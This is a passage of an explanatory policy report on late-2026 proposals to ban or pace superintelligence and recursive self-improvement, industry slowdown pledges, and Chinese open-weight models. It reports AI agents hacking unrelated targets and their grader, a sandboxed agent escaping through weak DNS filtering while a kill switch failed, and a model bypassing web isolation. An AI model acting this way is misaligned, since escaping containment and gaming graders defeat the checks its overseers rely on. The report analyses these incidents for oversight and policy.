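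Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that "we shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that could turn out either very well or very badly. Speaking in a personal capacity, the Google DeepMind software engineer Swante Scholz said a ban "would be a positive change for the foreseeable future". His wording suggests a ban the country might one day lift, which is closer to Marcus's position than to the bill's.

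### From a six-month pause to a permanent ban

The bill draws on two earlier public appeals organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. In March 2023, an open letter called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It urged that the pause be public and verifiable, and that governments impose a moratorium if companies did not agree to pause quickly. Neither the pause nor the moratorium took place.

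The institute's October 2025 statement, whose signatories included AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, sought a longer restriction on a more distant technology. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do it safely and controllably. The statement described superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, a much higher standard than outperforming humans on most of them.

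Sanders quoted both appeals in the findings of an earlier bill, according to a draft from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026). He introduced that bill in March 2026 to stop the construction of AI data centers until Congress passed safety legislation. It would have limited future computing capacity but let companies train any model in their existing data centers. The September bill restricts development directly. It takes the temporary pause from the 2023 appeal and the prohibition from the 2025 appeal, but drops the condition for lifting the prohibition. A future Congress could repeal the ban, but scientists could not end it by showing that superintelligence was safe.

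Days after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Hinton, Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating AI research could trigger an "intelligence explosion" and urged governments to act, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026). Casar later took up that narrower concern. On November 6, the day after METR published its estimate for Anthropic, he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). In an interview released on November 11, he said a "skinny bill" on it would be "a really important priority" in the new Congress.

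### How a law could define recursive self-improvement

The existing bill contains little language that Casar could reuse. It uses the term once, without defining it, and its trait about automating research covers both ordinary programming help and the feedback loop he fears. A narrower law would have to distinguish between them.

One approach is to forbid a fully closed loop, in which AI systems build their successor without human involvement. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who doubts that superintelligence is near, considers this a more important and tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds or superintelligence. He distinguishes automating tasks from automating a process, and says that neither necessarily produces faster progress or self-improvement. He expects people to keep doing the hard-to-specify work between tasks, such as choosing what to try next.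 He considers this bottleneck essential for human control, and a closed loop would remove it.

This definition would not cover today's programming assistants. The highest level of automation on Anthropic's own scale is still at 0%, and Narayanan interprets even that level as autonomy on single tasks rather than on the whole process. But a company could evade the rule by paying an employee to approve every decision without reading it. To prevent that, a law would have to require that the people who approve changes understand them and have time to reject them, which is difficult to write into a criminal statute.

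A second approach is to cap the share of research that AI systems do with little supervision. Anthropic has measured a similar share at its own company, which rose from 1% to 26% in five months. But the figure depends on how a company divides its work into tasks and what it counts as supervision, so a developer near the cap would be tempted to redefine both.

A law could also define the problem by its effect, an acceleration that feeds on itself. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, analyze when this would happen. A simplified version of the reasoning starts with R, the total research done so far, and S, the quality of AI software, and assumes

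S = R^r

where r measures the returns to research. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, better software means more research per day, so R grows at a rate proportional to S, and therefore to R^r. The time R takes to double is then proportional to R^(1 − r). When r is greater than 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and progress accelerates until something else limits it. When r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer.

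Nobody knows r well enough to make it a legal test. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a more detailed model, in which AI must both take over more research tasks and run more efficiently on the tasks it already does. Neither improvement can replace the other. In simulations based on recent progress, a self-sustaining acceleration occurred 49% of the time. Uncertainty about efficiency accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the result, more than all the other inputs combined. A prosecutor could not prove a crime with a probability near 50%, but a regulator could reduce the uncertainty about efficiency by requiring companies to report how much compute their AI researchers use and what they achieve with it.

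Detecting self-improvement would require access inside the company. Much of it could happen through thousands of small experiments rather than one large run, so power use and chip purchases would reveal little. The useful records would be logs of which person or AI system launched each experiment, histories of changes to the training code, and records of how compute was divided between staff and AI agents. METR produced its estimate for Anthropic only because the company gave it internal data. Even then, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. A legal ban would need inspectors whom companies could not refuse and who could see the unredacted evidence.

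The closed-loop definition looks the most workable if it comes with those inspections, since inspectors can use logs to check whether people made the main decisions. But the definition might apply too late. If research accelerates sharply while people still approve each step, a company could make years of progress in a few months without breaking the law.

### Public opinion and prospects in Congress

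Polls taken before the bill found majority support for a pause or a conditional ban, though the numbers depended on the question. In April 2023, shortly after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, the research group Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% of American adults would support a pause on AI research and 25% would oppose it. YouGov's polls on the letter that month found 58–61% in favor, depending on the framing.

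The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults about "superhuman" AI between September 29 and October 5, 2025. In the survey, 64% thought developers should not build it until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The institute was campaigning for a prohibition, and its 64% figure combines people who want proof of safety with people who want a permanent ban. These polls predate most of the events that prompted the bill, and none included questions about prison terms or the loss of models that people already use. Other concerns may matter more to voters. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) cites a recent poll in which Americans had become more worried about AI's effects on the environment.

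The bill has little chance of passing. Cappelletti reported in September that it faced "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress. That Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and bills that have not passed expire with it, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs. Trump holds the veto until his term ends in January 2029, regardless of the November midterm elections, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. He told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". In the Senate, opponents can also block most bills that have fewer than 60 supporters.

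A skinny bill would face the same president but might attract a wider coalition. Casar thinks it could win some Republican votes. Hawley's bill shows that at least one Republican senator takes superintelligence seriously, and Sanders has found an ally against data centers in Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. But Hawley proposed a federal testing program rather than a ban, so Republicans who see the danger may not support a ban.

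The main rival in the House is the Great American AI Act, the draft that would also override some state laws. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes a part on frontier models that defines terms such as "frontier AI framework", "critical safety incident" and "independent verification organization". These terms resemble those in the state transparency laws. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has a better chance of getting such a bill through his own party than Casar has of passing a ban. If Congress enacted the draft first, supporters of a ban on recursive self-improvement could try to add the ban by amendment and use the draft's independent verifiers to check compliance.

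## The AI companies' proposal to slow development, and the White House accord

On September 12, 2026, nine days after Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, one of the companies the bill targets, proposed that the whole industry slow down. Several rival executives endorsed the proposal within hours. By early December, OpenAI and Anthropic had each voluntarily held back some training, and six companies had signed a safety accord at the White House, but no law required any of them to slow down.

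### Amodei's September essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when the first open letter called for one, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

Two things changed Amodei's mind. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. The July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face also alarmed him. By his account, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, tried to hack the grader that scored their work, and acted as a devoted collective, with some "sacrificing themselves for the success of the group". The damage was small, but he worries that within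 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He hopes that with pacing, models would take an extra year or two to reach critical levels of capability.

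OpenAI's Sam Altman had just raised a similar idea with his staff. On September 11, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that he had discussed coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival companies. Within hours of Amodei's essay, Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had all agreed, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about the essays. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, disagreed.

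Critics suspected self-interest. In October 2025, David Sacks had accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture", meaning that it wanted rules that favored it and burdened smaller competitors. Amodei acknowledges in his essay that the company's support for regulation draws this charge, and the legislation he later outlined would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. That addresses the complaint about startups, but a speed limit could still protect whichever company was ahead when it took effect from its large rivals, since they could catch up to the limit but not pass it.

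In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) argues that the industry should not design its own oversight. He grants that Amodei is sincere but notes that every proposal benefits Anthropic and that the company can revise any of them. He is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He predicts that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the engineers beside them would eventually apply for jobs at the company.

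Anthropic has partly answered Karpf's objection. Amodei wants governments to make embedded evaluators mandatory, and METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic this autumn. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. But Anthropic still decides whether METR gets access, so the objection holds until a law takes that decision away from the company.

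### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". The main obstacle is antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without considering whether they had any benefits. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed not to train a model above some level of capability until 2028, their customers could argue that they had conspired to withhold better products. A company that violates the law can be fined up to $100 million, an executive can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

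Good motives are a weak defense against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe construction. The Supreme Court rejected this, holding that a defendant can't justify a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow development for safety reasons would be making nearly the same argument. In 1969 the Justice Department also sued the major American carmakers for conspiring to delay the development of pollution-control devices, and the companies settled.

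Any company can lawfully slow down on its own, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. Companies can also lobby together for a law that binds them all, and can usually develop common safety tests, since courts weigh the benefits of such standards against the harm to competition. A coordinated pause would be legally risky because the companies would be promising each other to hold back a model or training run. Even proposing one carries some risk, since the Federal Trade Commission can act against an invitation to collude that no rival accepts.

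Government encouragement alone would not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that tacit approval by federal officials did not protect oil companies that had fixed prices. The Justice Department can state in a "business review letter" that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, but customers could still sue. A voluntary agreement under Title VII of the Defense Production Act would provide a defense against those suits too, if the president sponsored it. A statute imposing the same limit on every developer would be safer still, because a company that obeys a law hasn't conspired with anyone. The statute would also bind companies that didn't want to slow down.

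### OpenAI's halt of September 20 to October 1

OpenAI stopped its own training without an agreement, eight days after Amodei's essay. It had already paused some frontier training in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also shifted resources toward safety.

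The September halt followed another escape. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an agent was doing an information-retrieval task inside a sandbox on September 20. It used a built-in search tool and tried unsuccessfully to reach a search engine directly. It then exploited weak filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones, to contact a public chatbot outside the sandbox. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. The company's kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

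OpenAI stopped training its newest models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. ChatGPT and its services for programmers kept working, so the halt did not cut off revenue from existing products. OpenAI could in principle have resumed the affected run from a checkpoint, but it decided to abandon that run and start a new one with more measures against misbehavior, even though its reward system already penalized escapes.

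The halt also coincided with OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Beaumont (2026) reported on September 28 in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" for avoiding unauthorized behavior.

A government could order a similar halt. An order that covered only the training run and not tool use would let much of the work continue, because agents that can still run code can do research while the main run is idle. Officials would also have to learn of the problem in time. OpenAI published its account on September 25, five days after the escape, and no official had to approve the restart. The company has since made halts faster. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

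### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, while OpenAI's training was still on hold, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" was Trump's new official name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Amodei, Musk, Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

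The accord recommends four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
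4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that several of these practices were already in place but were not always effective. For example, the model behind the Hugging Face attack had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. Outside auditors and board committees could help catch such failures, because the staff who build a control may be slow to admit that it doesn't work.

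The accord doesn't limit the size, speed or number of training runs, and it creates no new regulatory requirements. It says only that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Trump calling the accord "morally binding" and praising the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Huang objected to Amodei's plan but could sign the accord because it doesn't call for a slowdown.

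The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Those meetings could produce common tests or a shared method of reporting incidents. If the companies used the meetings to agree on a limit to training, the president's approval of the accord would probably not protect them from an antitrust suit, given the *Socony* ruling.

### The five principles for legislation

Amodei turned to legislation in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30 (Amodei, 2026). He wants Congress to slow the industry, but calls a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

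Some of his five principles extend duties that already exist under state law. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. They would also have to accept embedded evaluators. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control.

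The testing principle would also let the government stop a training run. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei as saying that the government should be able to block "internal frontier training/deployments" as well as commercial releases if the risk to the public is unacceptable. He wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", and that phrase fairly describes how his company experienced the June export-control order.

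Another principle would moderate the industry's pace by blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) supports the government's blocking power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgments, because he argues that the science of risk assessment is too immature. He prefers caps on the compute that companies use for AI research. Lifland's approach looks easier to start with because auditors can count chips more reliably than they can decide whether safety has improved enough, although Amodei's approach comes closer to measuring the danger itself.

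Amodei also writes in the essay that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" for state laws, and that obeying it should not shield a company from lawsuits over harm it negligently causes (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). This conflicts with the Great American AI Act's override of state laws.

### How much a waiting period would slow research

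The remaining principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei describes a spectrum from AI writing code to filter data, which companies have relied on for years, to models building their successors with no human intervention or understanding. He thinks the latter would be dangerous and could soon be possible. To set a limit before that point, he proposes a milder form of the delay that Lifland and colleagues suggested. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones, and an agency could extend the wait.

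A simple example gives a sense of the effect. Suppose newer models double a company's research speed every 180 days. A wait of w days then holds research to the speed that was possible w days earlier, which is this fraction of full speed:

2^(−w/180)

A 14-day wait leaves research at about 95% of full speed, a 60-day wait at 79%, and a 90-day wait at 71%. If models improved fast enough to double research speed every 30 days without a wait, a 60-day wait would leave research at only 25% of full speed. The example ignores much of what people contribute, but it shows that a fixed delay restrains a feedback loop more when the loop runs faster, which is why Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

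More detailed simulations predict a modest delay. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every incremental improvement, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. Research would continue during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. Both results come from the same underlying model, built by Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is only weak evidence for either. Both delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

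Anthropic has adopted a shorter waiting period for itself. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable, though safety and security work can continue. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) links the choice of 14 days, rather than the recommended 60 to 90, to pressure from investors. The mathematician Olle Häggström, a longtime critic of the race to superintelligence, thought the offer was grossly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes six more generations of Claude before humans lose control, and calculates that the waiting periods would delay that point by 84 days. He thinks Anthropic should stop regardless of what its competitors do.

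Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and says it may grow longer. He argues that unilateral restraint can't protect the public if even one company defects. This is a good argument for a law, but a less convincing defense of keeping the wait to 14 days, since Anthropic's own plan shows that it can accept some commercial cost.

Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. Amodei calls the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). More than 100 staff are moving to safety and security work, and the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. But in Lifland's simulation, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities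 by only two or three days, which he considers a slight underestimate. Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods during the delay, so the run can start with better ones.

### Measuring and enforcing a speed limit

Evaluators inside a company could check a waiting period fairly easily if they had the date each model finished training and logs showing which model every research job used. The word "significantly" would be harder to apply, because a company that updates its models continually could claim that no single update was a significant improvement. An agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait, so that small improvements would add up.

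A limit on the overall pace of progress would be much harder to enforce. Enforcement would require measuring that pace, and METR's work at Anthropic is the closest thing to a trial of such measurement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

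The main estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the company's score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

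If a law had capped progress at 1.5 times the earlier rate, Anthropic would have broken it by METR's main estimate but complied by another estimate of 1.4, which includes other developers' models. Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Publishing the evidence that Anthropic redacted might not settle the matter, because much of it had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

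Anthropic's own safety policy shows how this could go wrong. In August the company published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and included a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In November Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI dramatically accelerating research.

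With this much uncertainty, whether a speed limit had any effect would depend largely on who bore the burden of proof. Regulators would usually fail if they had to prove that a company was over the limit, but the same uncertainty would slow a company that had to show it was under the limit before starting its next large run. The second rule would be stricter than anything the companies have accepted, and it would need evaluators with a legal right to enter the companies' facilities and publish their findings.

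Congress could take up such a law in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said AI would be a top priority. But Trump could veto the law, and Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that an override was unlikely to get enough Republican support. Amodei's proposals have also met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

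## How capable and how widely used Chinese open-weight models are

The ground American companies would lose by slowing down, as Amodei proposes, depends on who is close behind them. Of these competitors, outsiders can best examine the work of a handful of Chinese companies that publish their models' weights. As of early December 2026, the best of these Chinese models is about level with the best American models on the market three to five months earlier, depending on the test, though it is weaker on some kinds of work. Many American companies already build on models like it.

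### The developers and their models

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, made these models famous. On January 20, 2025, it published R1, which wrote out long chains of reasoning before answering and came close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token, and its MIT license lets anyone use, change or sell it. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, cost $5.6 million, excluding research and failed experiments. Many investors took this for the whole cost of competing with OpenAI, and a week after R1 came out Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day.

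The open-weight models of summer 2026 can do many of the long programming jobs that built Anthropic's business. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) is right to contrast them with R1, though its claim that no one used R1 for economically valuable work is surely an exaggeration.

The strongest Chinese open-weight models now come from Moonshot AI in Beijing. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, with 2.78 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of them active. Kimi K3.1 Pro followed on October 23. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the same base model with much more reinforcement learning. It costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a third less than K3. Moonshot put its weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).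 Moonshot's licenses have been a little stricter than DeepSeek's. The Kimi K2 license, for example, requires very large commercial products to display the model's name.

DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026 under an MIT license, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. At launch it cost $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, published GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 soon after. Alibaba's Qwen family covers the widest range of sizes. Qwen 3 came in versions from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters under the permissive Apache 2.0 license, and the smallest can run on a phone. Alibaba doesn't release the weights of some of its best models, however. MiniMax and the phone maker Xiaomi also compete near the top. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro among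 the models that K3.1 Pro overtook.

### How far behind they are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), gives the most recent general estimate. It uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that scores old and new models on the same scale. For each open model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind closed models.

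The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finds larger gaps, though for older models. It fits models and test questions to one scale, much as Ho and colleagues did for their estimate of algorithmic progress. A difference of Δ points between two models multiplies the odds of solving a task by

10^(Δ/400)

so a model 200 points ahead has about 3.2 times the odds. If the weaker model solves half of a set of tasks, the stronger one solves about three quarters. On this scale CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind the frontier in spring 2026, level with OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025, using nine benchmarks in five areas, according to Digital Today. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model similar to GPT-5.2, which had come out six months before it.

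Governments worry most about hacking, so researchers have estimated the gap in hacking ability separately. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the gap at 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the estimate rests on 70 narrow tests, and the gap was somewhat longer for attacks with many steps. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI's Barry, placed GLM-5.3 between two closed models, GPT-5.4 from March and GPT-5.5 from April, on an index of hacking tests.

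Moonshot has since released a more capable open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 8, 2026) describes tests on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses than the older ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5, though neither finished the hardest network. Moonshot released the model's weights about five months after Mythos 5 came out on June 9.

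| Source | Date (2026) | Open model | What the tests covered | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | five areas of ability | 8 |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | general ability | 6 |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | hacking | 4–7 |
| Barry | October | GLM-5.3 | hacking | 6–7 |
| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | general ability | 3 |
| AISI | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | hacking simulated networks | 5 |

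Part of the spread comes from timing. Chinese developers release strong models every few months, and between releases the gap grows by a day each day. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and the same model was 93 days behind a month later.

The choice of tests matters more. Developers can train toward a public benchmark, deliberately or by accident. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, CAISI measured 75% for GLM-5.2 and 81% for GPT-5.5. On an unpublished test that CAISI wrote itself, which requires translating a program from one programming language to another, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. All the models scored above 94% on the mathematics tests in the same assessment, so those tests hardly separate them.

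Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) relays a popular complaint on the forum Hacker News that the DeepSeek assessment was a "hit piece" that relied on these hidden tests. Outsiders can't check an unpublished test, and CAISI belongs to a government with an interest in the result. But Epoch AI, which is private, found something similar when it gave six models 11 tasks from its own office. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the open-weight models "struggled even on well-defined tasks", while the best closed models did well on those and failed mainly at open-ended research.

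*Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean programmers' forum, gathers K3.1 Pro's own results, which are just as uneven. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents working at a command line, K3.1 Pro is less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5. On ProgramBench, which requires rebuilding a whole program, it scores 31.5 against 65.0 for a closed rival. So "three months behind" may be fair for common programming work but much too generous for harder or less familiar work.

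All of these estimates also leave out models that American companies use internally and have not released. If a company's best internal model is two months ahead of its best product, a three-month gap on the market becomes a five-month gap once that model is counted. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, but Moonshot waited only 12 days between selling access to K3.1 Pro and publishing its weights. The internal gap matters for who automates AI research first, while the public gap matters to someone choosing a product or planning an attack.

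The gap may not be closing. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended the trend on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that the gap would reach zero on that date. He did not believe this forecast, because the average gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. When the date came, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on a related index. Raschka's past figures show no steady trend either. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at launch in 2024, R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95.

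### Scarce chips and efficient designs

Chinese developers have managed this with much less computing power. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China about 15%. American chip controls explain part of the gap, and Chinese chip production has not closed it. In December 2025 Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei's total AI chip output in 2026 would provide about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. In the Council's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, McGuire nevertheless says that Kimi K3 is likely the best open-weight model of its time.

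Chinese developers say a shortage of chips holds them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were the problem and that money never had been. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical head of Qwen, estimated that American companies had ten to a hundred times as much computing power. He said his own team used most of its computing power to serve customers, and he gave Chinese companies less than a 20% chance of overtaking the leaders within three to five years.

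A shortage of computing power has encouraged Chinese developers to design more efficient models. Kimi K3 uses under 4% of its parameters to process each token. DeepSeek developed a way to compress the data a model stores about the text it has already processed, which reduces the memory needed for long conversations. It also trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so Chinese and American competitors can copy them.

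For a single training run the gap is also smaller than the national totals imply. If Moonshot pretrained Kimi K3 on 40 trillion tokens, the number used in earlier examples, the run took

6 × (1.04 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) ≈ 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP

That is above the EU's threshold and the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, unlike the earlier Kimi K2.5. It is also at least a quarter of what most 2026 Claude models used, since those stayed below 10^26. The American advantage is probably greatest in running experiments before a training run and serving customers after it. A Chinese company can put a large share of its chips into one good run and use others' published research or models in place of some experiments.

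### Distillation

Distillation works roughly as follows. The developer collects a large set of tasks in areas where its own model, the student, is weak. It sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, and stores the answers, along with any reasoning or tool use that the teacher reveals. It throws out the bad ones, for example programs that fail their tests. It then trains the student on the rest, adjusting the parameters to make the teacher's text more probable. In symbols, the training minimizes

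L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the task, yₜ is the teacher's token number t, and p is the probability the student gave to that token. This is the same calculation as in pretraining, on far less text of far higher quality. Afterward the student can practice on new tasks while the teacher grades its attempts.

Training one model on another's outputs is ordinary and legal when a company owns both, and DeepSeek measured how well it works in its R1 paper. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples, largely generated by R1, and the model then solved 73% of the problems on a difficult American high-school mathematics contest. The same base model solved only 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it with extensive reinforcement learning. A small developer that can train on a stronger model's outputs can avoid a lot of expensive trial and error.

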